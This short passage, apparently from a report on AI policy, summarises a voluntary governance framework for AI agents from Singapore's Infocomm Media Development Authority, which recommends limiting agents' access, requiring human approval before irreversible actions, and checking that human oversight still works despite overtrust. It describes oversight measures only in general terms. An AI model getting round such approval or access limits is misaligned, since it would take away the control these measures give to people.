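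In the same month, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary governance framework for agents. It recommends limiting their access in advance and requiring human approval at significant points, such as before irreversible actions. It also warns that people may come to trust an agent too much because it has worked well before, and advises companies to check whether their human oversight still works.
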